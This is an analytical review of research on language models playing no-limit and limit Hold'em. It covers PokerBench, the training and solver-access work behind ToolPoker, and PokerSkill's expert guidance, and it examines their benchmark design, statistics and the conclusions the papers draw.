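*PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) contains 11,000 situations from six-player no-limit Hold'em, 1,000 before the flop and 10,000 after it, each labelled with a solver's preferred action. It includes only hands that the solver plays one way more than half the time. Folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising are each correct equally often. Without that balance, a model that always folded would have scored close to 90%.

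The table shows how often each model chose the solver's action and, for bets and raises, the solver's amount. The untrained models saw five worked examples in the prompt, and the trained ones had practised on 110,000 other situations.

| Model | Before the flop | After the flop | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 37.8% | 15.0% | 26.0% |
| ChatGPT 3.5, untrained | 41.8% | 18.8% | 30.0% |
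| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 44.3% | 34.3% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4, untrained | 55.0% | 52.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemma 2B, trained | 62.7% | 41.6% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 79.8% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 80.1% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

The scores of models without poker training are out of date. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, and the best models of 2026 lose about a tenth of that. The effect of training on a small model is of more lasting interest. After training, Llama 3 8B chose the right kind of action, ignoring bet sizes, 81% of the time, up from 40%. Guessing among the legal kinds of action would be right between a third and a half of the time, so the untrained model may have been doing no better than guessing.

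The percentages for GPT-4 and the trained Llama 3 appear to come from 1,000 situations before the flop and 1,056 after it, because a run on all 11,000 could not give those overall figures. Even with this smaller sample, the standard error is only about one point.

To check that higher scores mean better poker, Zhuang and colleagues saved copies of Llama 3 8B at three stages of training, when it scored 59%, 66% and 78%, and had each pair play 50,000 hands heads-up. The 78% copy beat the 66% copy by 25 bb/100 and the 59% copy by 51, and the 66% copy beat the 59% copy by 35. The standard error was about 6, so the order is reliable. But all three copies came from one model's training, so the check does not show that the score can rank models built in different ways.

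The trained Llama had scored 78% to GPT-4's 54%, but it lost a match against GPT-4 by 22 big blinds per 100 hands. This gives some reason to doubt that its higher score means it plays better. However, the match lasted only 1,000 hands, so the standard error is about 41 big blinds per 100 hands and the loss could easily be bad luck. The record of how the two models played is better evidence than the result.

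Before the flop, the trained model played more like the solver. It opened with a raise 27% of the time against GPT-4's 15%, and it mixed some bluffs into its re-raises, while GPT-4 re-raised only with its very best hands. After the flop, the trained model became passive, averaging 0.31 bets or raises per round on the flop and turn against GPT-4's 0.82.

In 15 of 60 hands, GPT-4 also made a donk bet, which means betting into the player who raised before the flop without waiting for that player to act. Solvers rarely do this because the earlier raiser usually has the stronger range. The training data were based on the assumption that both players followed the solver, so they contained few such bets, and the trained model lost all 15 hands.

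### Why a test of single decisions can overstate strength

A model that makes the solver's choice 80% of the time plays a four-decision hand without a mistake only 41% of the time, if its mistakes are independent. PokerBench counts a doubtful fold before the flop and a bad call for a whole stack as one error each, although the call can lose a hundred times as many chips.

The test also takes every situation from hands in which both players followed the solver, so it leaves out those that arise in real play from a model's own mistakes or its opponent's unusual bets. Provost and colleagues similarly object that handpicked situations do not cover the full range a poker player meets.

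Scoring a single preferred action can also reward a player for using the wrong frequencies and penalise equilibrium play. Suppose the solver bets a certain hand 60% of the time and checks it 40%. PokerBench marks betting as correct, so a model that always bets scores 100% on that hand, while one that mixes exactly as the solver does scores 60%. Both actions have the same expected value here, so Zhuang and colleagues' argument that any strategy close to equilibrium must agree with their labels holds only where the solver almost always picks the same action.

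A player can also be closer to equilibrium and still lose. Zhuang and colleagues give the example of a player who always picks rock against one who splits evenly between rock and scissors. The second player is closer to equilibrium but can never win a round.

Testers can therefore use a test like PokerBench to check, with little compute, whether a training run is making progress. To compare different models, they still need to have the models play whole hands.

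### Training and then a solver

Dai and colleagues, who graded models' written poker reasoning, also tried to improve it, starting with Qwen2.5-7B. They first had the model imitate about 5,000 decisions by the equilibrium program CFR+, each with an explanation that GPT-5 mini had written using the program's action probabilities and each player's chance of winning.

Next came reinforcement learning, in which the model plays and the training makes well-rewarded choices more likely. The usual reward in poker is the chips won at the end of the hand, which says little about any one decision. Dai and colleagues instead computed a reward for every decision from the regrets of a solver:

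reward = (regret of the chosen action − average regret of the legal actions) / standard deviation of those regrets

If the regrets for folding, calling and raising are −2, 0 and 5, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 2.9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of about +1.4 for raising, −0.3 for calling and −1.0 for folding. A good fold gets a positive score under this rule even though it gives up the pot.

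The table gives chips won or lost over 100 games against each program, and the averages cover four programs. The equilibrium program was CFR+ in Leduc Hold'em and a neural-network version of the method in Limit Hold'em.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc, average | Leduc, equilibrium program | Limit, average | Limit, equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −73.0 | −68.5 | −121.6 | −101.0 |
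| Imitation, then regret rewards | −44.8 | −34.0 | −77.7 | −70.2 |
| With a solver (ToolPoker) | +6.9 | −3.0 | +45.0 | −5.0 |

(The paper prints −40.5 for the second Leduc average, but its four results average −44.8.)

Training alone reduced the losses but left the model well behind every program. Its explanations came to sound more professional without becoming much more accurate. In Leduc Hold'em, its score for principled reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93 out of 2, while its score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. In one printed hand, the trained model explained that the equilibrium strategy calls with probability 1 and then called, although the only legal actions were fold, check and raise.

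Dai and colleagues conclude that the imitation stage is necessary. As evidence they cite a loss of 64.5 chips to GPT-4.1 mini, but their table lists that result for a version that had the imitation stage and then trained by playing itself, with rewards only at the end of each game. The version with regret rewards and no imitation cut the average Leduc loss to the four programs from 73 to 59, about half of the full improvement.

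Their next system, ToolPoker, lets the model consult a solver. The model writes a query describing its cards, the shared cards, the pot and the legal actions. A single interface returns the solver's action, the chance of winning and both players' likely hands. Dai and colleagues chose one interface because a model that calls several tools in turn can carry an error from one call into the next.

To teach the model to use the solver, the researchers inserted queries and answers into the 5,000 imitation examples. They then trained the model with a reward of +1 for matching the solver's action and −1 for anything else. Correct formatting and queries that ran earned smaller rewards.

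Each match-up had only 100 games, so the small numbers in the last row mean little. If a typical Leduc game moves 3 chips, luck alone shifts the total by about 30, so a loss of 3 chips to CFR+ could reflect equal play or a clear disadvantage. The benefit of the single interface is just as uncertain. ToolPoker averaged +6.9 in Leduc Hold'em, while a version with several separate tools averaged +0.5.

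The jump from the second row to the third is too large to be luck, but it comes more from the solver's skill than the model's. When Dai and colleagues removed the reward for matching the solver's action, the model lost 58.5, 72.0 and 54.5 chips to three of the programs, about as many as before any training. ToolPoker's remaining mistakes are consistent with this explanation. The model sometimes makes a reading error, describing the situation wrongly in its query, and sometimes an action error, receiving the right action but playing another. The solver has taken over forming a belief, the step between reading and acting.

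Some of these mistakes may come from the training data. In the one example that Dai and colleagues print, each player has put 10 chips into the pot, but the number in the query is 6. The query lists raise, fold and check as the legal actions, but the example's final answer is "call".

A useful control would be a plain program that sends correct queries to the same solver and plays the moves it returns. Its score would be the ceiling, and ToolPoker's shortfall would measure the model's contribution, which is probably negative. Dai and colleagues did not run such a program against the same opponents.

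They report that when the solver is only sometimes available, factual accuracy falls first, while the grades for principled and consistent reasoning hold up. They infer that the model has learned the core of the strategy. But they give no chip results for this condition, and in their earlier experiment, a model whose written reasoning resembled a professional's still lost.

### Written guidance from experts

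PokerSkill, which Li and colleagues released in May 2026, gives a language model written advice during play, without training it or consulting a solver. At each decision, ordinary code labels the situation, for example with one of 23 classes of hand and one of about 60 patterns of earlier betting. The code uses these labels to select relevant pages from a library of advice that experienced players among the researchers wrote. It then lists reasonable options, and the model picks one and chooses the size of any bet.

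Much of the advice takes the form of budgets. Each class of hand has a limit on how much betting it can do and how much it can call:

remaining budget = starting budget − sum of the weights of the bets so far

A bet of three quarters of the pot has a weight of 1.0, and bigger bets weigh more. Suppose Ann has the second-highest pair possible with the shared cards, and her other card is as high as it can be. She starts with a betting budget of 1.8. Betting three quarters of the pot on both the flop and the turn brings it down to −0.2, so the code normally stops offering her a value bet on the river.

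Li and colleagues tested three models over at least 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI. They also tested the rules without a model by always taking the first option on the list. The ± figures are standard errors, and the last two columns are differences calculated from the published scores.

| Player | Unaided (bb/100) | With PokerSkill | Gain over unaided play | Gain over the rules alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
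| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 7.5 ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 12.4 ± 5.3 | 5.2 ± 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 8.3 ± 7.0 | 4.5 ± 6.7 |
| Rules without a model | not applicable | −13.2 ± 1.9 | not applicable | not applicable |

The guidance clearly helped GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The rules without a model did exactly as well as GPT-5.5 without the rules, and only GPT-5.5 with the rules did significantly better than the rules alone. An appendix describes the paper's ± figures as 95% intervals instead of standard errors. If that is right for the PokerSkill runs, Claude Opus 4.6 with the rules also did significantly better than the rules alone.

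Always taking the first listed option is a crude way to play the rules. A program that chose among the options at random, or by a slightly better fixed rule, might lose less than 13.2 bb/100, which would make the models' contribution smaller.

In the one hand that Li and colleagues print in full, GPT-5.5 had little to decide. It held the five and four of clubs. Before the flop it raised and gave "GTO range table" as its only reason, referring to a table supplied in the prompt. The flop gave it a chance of a straight, and the only option on the list was a bet of a quarter of the pot. On the turn the only option was to check. The river didn't complete the straight, and the options were a large bluff, a small bet or a check. GPT-5.5 bluffed 21 big blinds into a pot of 28. The bluff was first on the list, so following the rules alone would also have led to a bluff. Once the flop was dealt, the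 model contributed only the exact size of two bets. One hand can't show where its gain of 7.5 bb/100 over the rules came from, but a tester could count how often the list has more than one entry and how often the model departs from the first.

The advice contains two mistakes about bluffing on the river. The prompt gives the ratio of bluffs to strong bets as if it were the share of all bets that are bluffs, so for the 21-chip bet it gives 43% instead of the correct 30%. Elsewhere it correctly gives a two-to-one ratio of strong bets to bluffs for a pot-sized bet. The prompt also states that a player with a worthless hand has nothing to lose by bluffing on the river, although the bluffer loses the bet whenever the opponent calls.

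A model that followed this advice literally would bluff too often. GTO Wizard AI does not punish frequency mistakes, so the score of −5.7 shows that guidance reduces value mistakes, but it is not evidence that the guided model is hard to exploit.

### The comparison with Slumbot

Li and colleagues point out that all three guided models lost less to GTO Wizard AI than the older program Slumbot did. Slumbot lost 19.4 bb/100, with a standard error of 4.1. GPT-5.5 lost 13.7 bb/100 less than Slumbot, a difference of about three standard errors, so luck is unlikely to explain it.

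This comparison does not establish that guided GPT-5.5 would beat Slumbot. GTO Wizard AI may have changed since Slumbot's match in 2022. Slumbot also prepared its strategy in advance for a limited set of bet sizes, which Provost and colleagues regard as a weakness other programs can exploit. GTO Wizard AI may be especially good at exploiting it because it works out its strategy during the hand. The same comparison would also rank unaided GPT-5.5 and the rules without a model ahead of Slumbot. Li and colleagues call the comparison indirect, and a direct match would settle the question.

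### Whether the models already knew the strategy

Li and colleagues explain their result by what they call the decision-binding problem. Language models have read poker books and solver analyses and can explain the odds of a call or the purpose of a bluff, but at the table several principles apply at once, and the model acts on the wrong one. On this view, PokerSkill adds little knowledge and mainly points the model to the relevant part of what it already knows. Alternatively, the experts' tables may supply the skill, with the model mostly following them.

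Li and colleagues' best evidence is that GPT-5.5 with the rules beat both GPT-5.5 alone and the rules alone, so the model must be adding something when it chooses among options or picks a bet size. But the prompts are detailed, with tables of starting hands and their frequencies and numerical budgets for each class of hand, and they describe the betting budget as binding. The experts had studied solvers, so some solver knowledge reaches the model through their tables even though no solver runs during play.

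Part of the gain may have nothing to do with strategy. The code classifies the model's hand, which removes many misreadings. Li and colleagues cite a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four on a board of 5, 4, 3, 4, 3 but believed it held a king and a queen. They describe the real hand as three fours, but it is a full house. The limits on betting also prevent large, risky bets, and an overly cautious player loses less to GTO Wizard AI than an overly bold one.

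In a pilot experiment separate from PokerSkill, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues trained an open Qwen model on posts from a poker forum. The model learned the vocabulary and some rules of thumb, but not the logic of balancing a whole range. Training on text about poker, at least in this form, did not give the model the knowledge that Li and colleagues assume language models have.

In their main experiment, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues condensed 250 million solver decisions into short written rules, each explaining why the solver plays two similar hands differently. With the rules in the prompt, the average error in the action probabilities stated by eight model configurations fell from 21 to 10 percentage points, and the models' top choice matched the solver's 76% of the time, up from 57%. So models can apply a good rule to a hand they have not seen. But the software needed solver output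 for that hand to pick the right rule, which gave the models information about the answer even though they never saw the answer itself.

The evidence so far suggests that the help supplies most of the strategy and the strongest model adds some judgement. A direct test would have GPT-5.5 write its own advice for each of PokerSkill's labels, in separate conversations, and then use the same code to retrieve that advice instead of the experts'. If losses fell as far as they did with the experts' tables, the model already had the knowledge. A second test would supply the labels without any advice, to measure how much of the gain comes from reading the situation correctly. A third would replace GPT-5.5 with a small, weak model. If it did nearly as well, that would suggest the strategy comes mainly from the tables.

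With 5,000 hands per version, such a test could reliably detect only differences of about 8 bb/100 or more, as large as GPT-5.5's whole gain. Detecting a difference half that size would take about 20,000 hands per version, which would cost $6,000 per version at GPT-5.5's price of 30 cents a hand.

### What each condition leaves to the model

A model's score with help means little without the model's score without the help and the score the help achieves without the model. PokerSkill reports both, while ToolPoker reports only the first. For a model trained on expert decisions, the nearest equivalent of the second is the teacher's own score. The table lists what the model still has to do in each condition.

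| Condition | What the help supplies | What the score measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | nothing beyond the rules, the history of the hand and the legal actions | reading, belief and choice of action, all at once | GPT-5.5 loses 13.2 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI |
| Written guidance | a correct reading of the hand, an expert plan and a short list of options | following advice, choosing among the options and sizing bets | GPT-5.5 loses 5.7 bb/100 to the same program |
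| Training on expert decisions | a strategy learned from the teacher before the test | how well the model extends the teacher's choices to new situations | Llama 3 8B goes from 26% to 78% on PokerBench |
| Solver access | the belief and the action | describing the situation correctly and copying the answer | ToolPoker loses 3 chips to CFR+ over 100 games of Leduc Hold'em |
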